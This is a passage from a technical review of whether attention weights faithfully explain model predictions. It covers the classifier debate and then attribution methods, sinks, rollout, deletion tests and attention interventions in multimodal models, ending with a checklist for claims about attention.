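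Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one by one, from most to least attended, until the decision flipped. They compared this order with a random one and with one based on gradients, which measure how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight. Redundancy affects all of these orders, so the comparison is fairer than the test with a single item. Attention often beat the random order but was clearly worse than gradients. In ten of the 16 classifiers that had an encoder (a network that mixes information between words before the attention step), the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In all 16, gradients flipped the decision sooner on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did.

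Gradients have an advantage here because they are signed. An attention weight is never negative, so the most attended sentence may support a class that the model rejected, in which case removing it would strengthen the decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that they tested importance only for the chosen class, and that someone could define importance as influence towards any class.

The results depended heavily on the encoder. When the network combined each word only with its near neighbours, decisions flipped after far fewer removals than with a recurrent network. With no encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for the averaging model.

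The test would need changes to work for next-word prediction. With a whole vocabulary of possible outputs, almost any disturbance might change the most probable word, so a flip would mean much less.

### "An explanation" and "the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak rank correlations convincing but made two objections to the argument from adversarial weights.

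Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that Jain and Wallace had searched freely for alternative weights for each text. In a real classifier, a trained part of the network computes the weights, and the same part has to work for every text. For an average IMDb review, the search could adjust 179 weights, one per word, to keep a single output the same, so its success is unsurprising. Nobody had shown that a trained model could produce such weights.

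They also argued that attention provides "an explanation", not necessarily the only one. If a review calls a film both dull and badly acted, either remark could explain the negative rating without ruling out the other.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests on LSTM classifiers.

1. **Equal weights.** They trained each classifier again with the same weight on every word. If it does as well as before, it didn't need attention, and its weights can't settle the argument.
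2. **Random seeds.** They trained eight copies that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies between ordinary models.
3. **Guided model.** They gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too.
4. **Trained adversary.** They trained a second model $a$ to match the predictions of the first model $b$ while using different attention, by minimizing

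$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the difference between the two predictions, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making the attention different. The table gives F1 scores for the equal-weights test and the guided model.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, own weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
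|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded the two news datasets because equal weights lowered the score by less than 0.01 on them. One of the two is 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found by far the weakest correlations for any classification task. Changing the random seed hardly altered attention on SST, but it altered attention considerably on hospital notes for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those notes less remarkable.

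On every dataset, the simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. It usually performed much worse with the adversarial model's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about the words that adversarial training can't easily reproduce.

This conclusion is right about the words but doesn't settle whether the weights are faithful. The adversary is also an LSTM, and its hidden states can move information from an important word to an unimportant one. Its attention weights would then be wrong for a network without context, but they would still correctly show which hidden states the adversary used. The guided test also scores the simple network against the correct answers. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against evaluating faithfulness this way, because a faithful explanation should also work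 for a model's mistakes.

The trained adversary's results partly confirm Jain and Wallace's findings. On IMDb, the adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 score of 0.905, slightly above the original model's. On the diabetes task, a similar divergence (0.646) lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the earlier results "a considerable exaggeration", which is fair for the diabetes task but less so for IMDb.

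The objection about freely chosen weights therefore invalidates Jain and Wallace's evidence for their second premise, but the adversary's results are better evidence for it on some datasets. The objection about "an explanation" refutes the premise itself, but only for plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that the requirement makes sense for someone who wants to know what the output depended on. They don't challenge the first premise, but it has a weakness, because nobody has shown that gradients or word removal are faithful. Jain and Wallace say that they don't treat these measures as ground truth.

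Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the trained adversary also assumes that two models with the same predictions must have reasoned in the same way. This is doubtful, because two models could label the same film review negative based on different words. Two different sets of attention weights could then both be faithful, each to its own model.

### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned the purpose of the debate over attention as explanation. Most researchers in the debate want to find the input words that mattered most for a prediction, usually for the model's developer. Attribution methods are designed for this purpose and follow the whole calculation from input to output. Attention weights describe one step in the middle, where the hidden states may already mix information from several words. Convenience is a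 poor reason to use attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one additional pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

The best defense of attention weights is that they measure something different from attribution scores. An attribution score for "cake" measures the word's total effect on the output, but not the step at which the model used it. Bastings and Filippova agree that the role of attention is worth studying for its own sake, and they cite work that identified distinct functions for different heads. Attention weights are also part of the model's calculation, so if a head gives a position a weight of 0, we know without an attribution method that nothing passes directly from that position through that head. A large weight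 is less informative, because the value it multiplies may be close to zero.

Attribution methods have faults too. Removing a word creates an unnatural input, and the output may change for that reason alone. A list of scores for single words also can't show how words jointly affect the output. But attention weights have the additional problem that a developer can train a model so that its weights mislead whoever inspects them.

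### A mathematical comparison

Until 2024, most of the evidence came from experiments. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived formulas for a text classifier with a single transformer-style attention layer. With one head, its output is $f = W_\ell \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$, where $v_t$ is the value of word $t$ and $W_\ell$ is the final layer. The gradient with respect to the word's vector $e_t$ is then

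$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\,W_v^{\top} W_\ell^{\top} + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell\Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big)\,W_k^{\top} q$$

$W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, $d$ is the length of the keys, and $q$ is the query of the position used for the decision. The first term is the word's effect through its value. The second is its effect through attention, since changing the word also changes how well its key matches the query. Both terms contain $\alpha_t$, which explains why attention and gradients correlate to some extent, but they also contain $W_\ell$, which the attention weights do not include.

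They also analysed LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For a long text without repeated words, the LIME score of a word is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,W_\ell\,\big(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, v_{h,t}\big)$$

where $h$ stands for the placeholder that replaces a removed word. The score compares what the word contributes with what the placeholder would contribute in the same position.

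The three-token example from the start shows that a token's attention weight does not determine its contribution to the output. The weights were 0.67 for the cake, 0.24 for the train and 0.09 for "the", with values (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). If the final layer is $W_\ell = (0, 1)$, the output is 0.58, of which the train contributes 0.49, "the" 0.09 and the cake nothing. If it is $W_\ell = (-1, 0)$, the cake contributes −2.0, although its attention weight is still 0.67.

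In a film review that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, while none of the other methods did. The researchers conclude that gradients and LIME provide more useful information than attention weights. Their formulas prove that, in the model they studied, attention omits something the output depends on, but not that gradients or LIME are faithful. The model has only one layer and leaves out the non-linear steps of a real transformer.

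### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still disagree about how the argument ended. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, describes a consensus that attention provides at least "an" explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) takes the same position for legal texts and supports it by removing the sentences that received the most attention and checking whether the prediction changes. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question contested and notes that most earlier studies tested classifiers rather than models that generate text.

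*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) takes the firmer view that raw attention weights are insufficient evidence of causal importance, and recommends intervening on heads instead. In support, it states that removing highly attended words often had little effect, while removing others could be catastrophic. This is more dramatic than Serrano and Smith's overall result, in which the most attended item usually mattered more than a random one.

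*CVTA* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for a model that predicts irregular time series, such as measurements from hospital patients. Removing the three most attended variables raised the squared error by 0.0417, while removing the least attended ones had almost no effect, and the paper calls the weights faithful. But the classifiers that Serrano and Smith criticized would also pass this test. They objected that another ranking did better than the attention weights, and comparing the top and bottom weights can't rule that out.

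According to *Warranted Attention* (2026), a high attention weight means that a large proportion was read from an item, not that the item strongly supports a prediction. Researchers can still use attention to build a better measure. *Jevidence* (2026) describes a method that learns to combine the attention of many heads to find the evidence for a decision. Between 43% and 47% of the total weight it learned was negative, so for many heads, more attention to a passage counted against that passage being the evidence.

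### What the classifiers settled

For recurrent text classifiers, both sides accept that a word's attention weight is an unreliable guide to how much the prediction depended on that word. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. The results also show that much of the problem comes from the encoder, since attention was considerably more reliable when each hidden state stayed close to its own word.

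The question remains unsettled for tasks that depend more on attention. Bastings and Filippova cite work in which making all the weights equal badly damaged a translation model but hardly affected text classification. Question answering may resemble translation, since Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights had a large effect on the CNN questions in Jain and Wallace's results. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the trained adversary failed to produce different weights for either question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another. This failure doesn't prove that no such weights exist, but it suggests that the film reviews were an easy case for the adversary.

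Jain and Wallace's two premises also conflict on the CNN questions. The output depended strongly on the weights, as it should if the weights explain it, but the weights agreed with gradients less than on most other tasks ($\tau$ = 0.20). Which result should count for more depends on what "importance" means, and the dispute did not settle the question. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some example, so they propose measuring the degree of faithfulness separately for each model, task and kind of input.

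## Why raw attention misleads in deep models, and what to use instead

Most classifiers studied in the attention debate had a single row of attention weights for each text. LLaVA-1.5-7b has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and what one head passes on can shrink, cancel out or travel through other words before it affects the answer. Researchers have proposed a correction for each of these problems, but most corrections solve only one.

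### The size and direction of the value

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the marker at the start of the input, whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a cake patch, whose value vector has length 3. The marker contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the cake patch contributes one of length 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The cake patch contributes more than three times as much as the marker, even though its weight is one ninth as large.

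In 2020 Goro Kobayashi and others proposed ranking positions by the length of this product:

$$\lVert \alpha_i v_i \rVert = \alpha_i \lVert v_i \rVert$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight of position $i$, and $v_i$ is its value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. The calculation needs only an ordinary forward pass.

However, a vector's length doesn't show its direction. If a second patch contributes a vector of length 0.3 that points the opposite way, the two contributions cancel, but both patches still rank high. A long vector may also point in a direction that the later layers don't use.

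### Information that arrives through other words

A position can also receive information from the image without attending to it. For example, suppose a model has two layers of one head each, and three positions: a cake patch, "eat" and "the". The weights below are invented, and they are rounded because a softmax never gives exactly 0 to a position that the mask allows.

| Position | Layer 1 weights on cake, "eat", "the" | Layer 2 weights on cake, "eat", "the" |
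|---|---|---|
| cake | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| "eat" | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 |
| "the" | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.7, 0.3 |

"The" gives no attention weight to the cake in either layer, but in layer 2 it attends mostly to "eat", which had taken in information from the cake in layer 1.

Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema published in 2020, estimates such indirect paths by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it received, so rollout first averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$, in which every position has a weight of 1 on itself:

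$$\tilde{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I), \qquad R = \tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_2\,\tilde{A}_1$$

In layer 2, the averaged row for "the" is (0, 0.35, 0.65). In layer 1, the averaged rows are (0.3, 0.7, 0) for "eat" and (0, 0.1, 0.9) for "the". The cake's share in the final state of "the" is therefore 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105, while the share of "eat" is 0.31 and that of "the" itself is 0.585.

The 0.105 figure depends on several doubtful assumptions. Rollout weights the old hidden state and the attention output equally, whatever their sizes. It ignores the values and the feed-forward parts, usually averages the heads, and treats every path as a positive contribution.

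Depth adds another problem in models with a causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that rollout moves to it stays there. If every later position gave it 0.3 of its attention (about the average share that Gupta and colleagues measured) in each of 32 layers, rollout would move 15% of the remaining share to it per layer. Rollout would end with 99.4% of the share on a token that contains no information about the picture.

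Rollout did poorly on Qwen2.5-VL-32B in *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025). Its maps had a rank correlation of −0.010 with human attention maps for the same questions, and raw attention reached only 0.015. A safer way to test for indirect paths is to block them, as Gupta and colleagues did with total blocking.

### Sinks

The start marker gets so much attention partly because of the softmax. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't set them all to zero at positions where it has nothing useful to add. If three content tokens all have a score of 0, each gets a weight of one third, and the head adds the average of their values to the hidden state. If a fourth token has a score of 5 and a value close to zero, it gets 98% of the weight, because $e^5$ is about 148 and $e^0$ is 1, and the head adds almost nothing. Training can favour such tokens, called attention sinks, because they let a head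 leave the hidden state almost unchanged. The first token is a convenient sink because every later position can attend to it.

Visual tokens can act as sinks too, as Fan and colleagues' merging test suggested for LLaVA's early layers. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, makes the related point that masking a highly attended region of an image may not change a model's prediction, citing a 2025 study of visual attention sinks by Seil Kang and others.

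Weighting by value length removes sinks whose values are small. Another correction subtracts the pattern that a word shares with tokens that have no content. Chen, Tan and Shen (2026), in *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, take the attention map of a word in the prompt, $A^t$, and subtract the average map of two neighbouring formatting markers, $A^s_1$ and $A^s_2$:

$$D_t = \max\!\big(0,\; A^t - \tfrac{1}{2}(A^s_1 + A^s_2)\big)$$

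If a patch receives 0.05 from "neck" and 0.04 from each marker, only 0.01 remains. The method assumes that the markers hold no information about the content, which is doubtful for markers that follow the image. In Gupta and colleagues' fruit experiment, such markers may have carried visual information to the answer.

Chen and colleagues report that 9.7% of their map's total fell on the correct part of an object, compared with 8.5% for the best alternative. However, five of the eight rows in their main comparison are inconsistent. A second measure divides the same quantity by the map's total over the foreground instead of the whole picture, so it should never be lower than the first, but in those rows it is.

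### Averaging over heads

Suppose one of a layer's 32 heads gives the cake a weight of 0.9 and the other 31 give it 0.01 each, for an average of 0.038. In another layer, all 32 heads give the cake 0.05. Averaging makes the cake appear to matter more in the second layer, although no head there singles it out.

Selecting the heads with the most attention isn't a reliable alternative. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a 2019 study of text models found that heads attending strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important when researchers removed them. Heads that responded to rare words had lower average attention but were essential for unusual inputs.

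Shen instead gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where it would raise the score of the generated word. Averaging the heads equally lowered the correlation with human maps only from 0.250 to 0.234. That comparison understates the problem with raw attention, because Shen's method had already multiplied each attention weight by its gradient before averaging the heads.

### The missing sign

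Attention weights are never negative, even for evidence against the answer. A restaurant review might contain both "good service" and "horrible garbage". If a model classifies the review as negative, attention can highlight both phrases, although "good service" counted against that classification.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They took the item with the largest score, $x^*$, removed it, and calculated the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat{y}$:

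$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If removing the most attended region raises confidence in "donut" from 0.70 to 0.78, $\Delta C$ is −0.08. The region was lowering confidence in "donut", so its positive score has the wrong sign. Liu and colleagues call this a violation. The table gives the share of violations for restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about photographs (VQA 2.0).

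| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| weight × size of gradient, without its sign | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| weight × sign of gradient only | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

For questions about photographs, removing the most attended item made the models more confident 40% of the time. Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors doesn't help, because lengths, like attention weights, are never negative and so can't show that an item lowered the model's confidence. On two of the visual models, removing the item this method ranked highest also raised confidence in about 40% of cases.

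Multiplying the attention weight by its gradient reduced violations most, but the test favours this score somewhat. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing an item, one of which sets its attention weight to zero, and this score is a first-order estimate of the effect of that change. They also found that adding layers to small text classifiers made violations more common for almost every method, so the 0.06 may be too optimistic for a model with 30 or more layers.

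### Different weights with the same output

In Jain and Wallace's experiments, very different attention weights often gave nearly the same prediction. This is partly because different weighted averages of the same values can be equal. If three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give an output of 1. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) recounts a 2020 proof by Gino Brunner and others that infinitely many sets of weights can produce the same output when the input has more positions than a head's value vectors have dimensions.

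These models easily meet this condition. Each value vector in a LLaVA-1.5-7b head has 128 numbers, while the picture and the text "the boy will eat the" together fill 581 positions. Even though the weights must add up to 1, they can change in at least 581 − 128 − 1 = 452 independent directions without affecting the head's output. So we can't determine from the output which weights produced it. We can still read the weights from the model, and changing them in other directions does affect the output.

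Brunner's team proposed removing the part of each row that has no effect. What remains is unique, but some of the remaining weights may be negative, and they may not add up to 1. Naim and Asher's version, which they call efficient attention, keeps the sum at 1. It projects a row of weights $a$ onto the space spanned by the columns of the value matrix $T$ and a column of ones:

$$a_{\text{eff}} = \text{proj}_{\text{Im}[T,\,1]}(a)$$

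They also claim to prove that no efficient weight can be negative, but this is false. With the values 0, 1 and 2, the attention weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become the efficient weights (0.818, 0.333, −0.152). These add up to 1 and give the same output, 0.03, but the last weight is negative, so we can't interpret the three numbers as shares.

Efficient weights are still unique, so they can be used to check whether two sets of weights differ in effect when the values are the same. Naim and Asher tested them only on small text classifiers like those in the 2019 dispute. The predictions stayed almost the same, which follows from the algebra.

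### Attribution methods for multimodal models

Several methods combine attention with other information, or do without it. (Integrated Jacobians suit CLIP, which produces a single similarity score, better than models that generate text.)

Gradient-weighted attention, which Hila Chefer and others introduced in 2021, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen word's score with respect to that weight. It sets negative products to zero, averages over heads, and adds up the results across layers:

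$$E_l = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\!\big(0,\; g_l^h \odot A_l^h\big), \qquad R \leftarrow R + E_l R$$

$H$ is the number of heads, $A_l^h$ holds the weights of head $h$ in layer $l$, $g_l^h$ holds their gradients, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. $R$ starts as the identity matrix. Like rollout, the method includes indirect paths, but only those along which more attention would raise the word's score. It discards evidence against the word, which is better than presenting it as support. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it had the fewest violations of the methods for transformer models. It needs one backward pass for each word it explains. However, when Shen applied it to Qwen2.5-VL-32B, its rank correlation with human maps was −0.153 using every layer and 0.171 using only the last 12.

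GLIMPSE, Shen's method, extends this approach to whole answers. It weights the heads as described above and each layer by the total size of its gradients, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. It then averages the maps of all generated words, giving more weight to words that the model predicted with high confidence and that relate closely to the prompt. The correlation with human maps rose to 0.250. An answer of 40 tokens requires 40 backward passes.

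The depth factor makes GLIMPSE unsuitable for finding the layers that matter. With Shen's preferred setting, $e^{0.2l}$, the factor gives the last ten layers 86% of its total weight before the gradients have any influence. Without the factor, the correlation fell to −0.167. Shen also cites an earlier study that explained another model by altering the image and found a correlation of −0.20 on the same human data. The explanation method can therefore change even the sign of the agreement between models and people, which is another reason to be cautious about the match between BLIP's attention and human gaze.

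Relevance propagation starts with the score of the chosen word and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score among the positions that contributed to it while keeping the total constant. The softmax breaks this conservation. Shen describes one remedy, which is to treat the attention weights as fixed and pass relevance only through the values. The relevance scores then omit the role of "eat" in directing attention to the cake, because that effect runs through the queries.

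*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of relevance propagation with other methods on Qwen2-VL-2B. It measured the overlap between each word's map and the object the word named, as a share of the total area the two covered. Both versions scored 9.9%, against 8.2% for raw attention and 5.7% for rollout. Relevance propagation also takes more work to set up, because Li and colleagues had to replace parts of the model and turn off the caching that speeds up text generation.

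The Token Activation Map (TAM) multiplies the final hidden state of each visual token by the output vector of the chosen word, as the logit lens does. It uses neither attention weights nor gradients, so it needs no backward pass and takes little compute. When a caption mentions a plate and then a fork, the uncorrected map for "fork" also highlights the plate, so TAM subtracts a weighted average of the maps for earlier words, scaled to remove as much of the overlap with them as possible. It then filters out isolated bright spots. TAM's overlap score was 27.4%, compared with 21.2% without these corrections.

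This result shows that TAM's maps are plausible, which is all Li and colleagues set out to test. Like other logit-lens readings of visual tokens, the maps can show where the model recognised a cake, but not whether the last position used that information. The subtraction also doesn't fully remove the influence of earlier words. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the TAM map for a duck's neck highlighted its wing.

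Intervening on a single head directly tests whether the model's answer depends on it. A researcher sets the head's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures how the answer changes. The average usually works better because it creates a less unusual hidden state. Testing every head of Qwen3-VL-8B once takes 1,152 runs for each input. Two heads that do the same job can both look unimportant when tested separately, because either can replace the other. Other heads, such as the rhyme heads in Gemma-3-27B, have much effect only as a group.

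### Deletion and insertion tests

Maps of important patches need a test that doesn't depend on whether they look right. A deletion test removes patches in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracks the model's confidence in its original answer. An insertion test starts with a blurred picture and restores the patches in the same order. Shen scaled confidence so that it is 1 with the full picture and 0 with the blurred one, and averaged it over the first 5%, 15% or 30% of patches. A good map gives a low average for deletion and a high one for insertion.

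| Map | Deletion, 5% | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 5% | Insertion, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw attention | 0.904 | 0.723 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| rollout | 0.975 | 0.901 | −0.089 | 0.133 |
| gradient-weighted attention, last 12 layers | 0.937 | 0.719 | −0.005 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.855 | 0.617 | 0.134 | 0.424 |
| human attention | 0.852 | 0.589 | 0.149 | 0.502 |
| confidence changing evenly | 0.975 | 0.850 | 0.025 | 0.150 |

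The last row, which is not from Shen, shows the scores if each patch changed confidence by the same amount. By this standard, raw attention clearly helped and rollout did not. A random order of patches would be a better baseline, but Shen doesn't report one.

Human maps did best in every column, although the people who made them knew nothing about the model. A map can therefore pass the test by marking whatever the question is about, without tracing how the model reached its answer. Agarwal cites a similar result from Neo and colleagues, who found that removing the tokens on an object usually hurt performance more than removing tokens selected by a gradient method. Maps that mark what the question is about would fail when a model relies on something people wouldn't think of, which is when an explanation is most useful. An average over ordinary photographs can hide these cases.

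Li and colleagues object that deletion tests don't work for generated text, because a model that receives a damaged picture may write different words. Shen avoids this by scoring the original answer instead of generating a new one. But the earlier words in that answer can help the model predict the later ones. After "rice with a serving", the text alone makes "spoon" likely, so the test may understate how much the model needed the picture to start that phrase.

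Removing patches also has the same faults as removing words. The input becomes unnatural, and redundant evidence can hide an effect. These tests also don't reliably detect wrong signs. Liu and colleagues found that standard faithfulness scores, some of which measure what happens when the top-ranked items are removed or kept, hardly differed between explanations with many violations and those with none.

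### Moving attention to the right place

If answers depend on where a model attends, directing its attention to the right object should correct some errors. *InCue* (Wu, Yu and Latecki, 2026) tested this on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large photographs. Attention already indicated fairly well where the evidence was. With 576 visual tokens, the half-size window that received the most attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B contained all the relevant objects for 78.5% of the questions, compared with 28.2% for a random window.

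In the most direct test, Wu and colleagues raised the attention scores of the tokens in and around the correct object, at all text positions and in all layers. Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on the number of visual tokens. Because the intervention changed only attention, this is good evidence that attention affects answers.

InCue itself has to find the object without help. It multiplies two maps, one of the model's attention and one of how sensitive the model's uncertainty is to a small change in each visual token. It then adjusts the visual tokens in six steps to move attention towards places where both maps are high. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.4% with 576 visual tokens, and from 70.7% to 75.4% with 1,024. Attention on the correct object increased together with the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer.

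Two controls support the claim that the location matters. In the first, Wu and colleagues used the true object as the target, and accuracy with 576 tokens reached 66.0–66.5%. When they shuffled the target's positions, accuracy stayed at 60.7–61.8%, about where it started. In the second control, they ran InCue and then masked the tokens that covered the object, on average 4 of the 576. Accuracy dropped from 64.4% to 37.7%, while masking the same number of tokens elsewhere lost no correct answers. This shows that the answers depended on the object, but masking would probably have lowered the unmodified model's accuracy as well.

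It is less clear how much of InCue's gain comes from attention, because adjusting a visual token changes its value as well as the attention it receives. When Wu and colleagues left the tokens unchanged and added InCue's target directly to the attention scores, the median result over 12 settings was 0.3 points below the unmodified model, and the best was 2.1 points above it. InCue gained 3.1 points in the same test.

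In some cases, attention moved to the right object but the answer was still wrong. Sometimes the object was so small that its visual tokens had already lost the necessary detail. In other cases, the model relied on its expectations instead of the image, for example that fire hydrants are red or tablecloths are white. When the model began with a confident wrong answer, the correct answer often became more likely but was still less likely than the wrong one after six steps. In one set of tests with InternVL3-8B, InCue corrected 150 wrong answers but also made 116 correct answers wrong.

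InCue is also slow. At full resolution, it raised the average time per question from 6.2 to 52.5 seconds, even though Wu and colleagues ran it only on the third of questions for which the model's uncertainty was highest.

### A checklist for claims about attention

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| A head attended to the cake. | Read the weight, and state the layer, the head and the position that attended. |
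| The head passed on a lot from the cake. | Multiply the weight by the length of the value, and compare with other positions. |
| Information about the cake reached the last position. | Swap in the cake's hidden states from another picture, or block indirect routes as well as the direct one. |
| The answer depended on the cake. | Block or replace its patches, and compare with the same number of other patches. |
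| The cake counted in favour of the answer. | Check that the answer becomes less probable without it. |
| A particular head was responsible. | Replace its output with its average, alone and together with heads that may do the same job. |
| A particular layer matters most. | Intervene on one layer or a narrow window at a time, with a method that doesn't favour late layers in advance. |
| More attention to the cake would correct the answer. | Raise attention there and, as a control, elsewhere, then count the answers corrected and broken. |
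| The model attends where people look. | Compare with a map of where people look in other pictures. This doesn't test what the answer depended on. |
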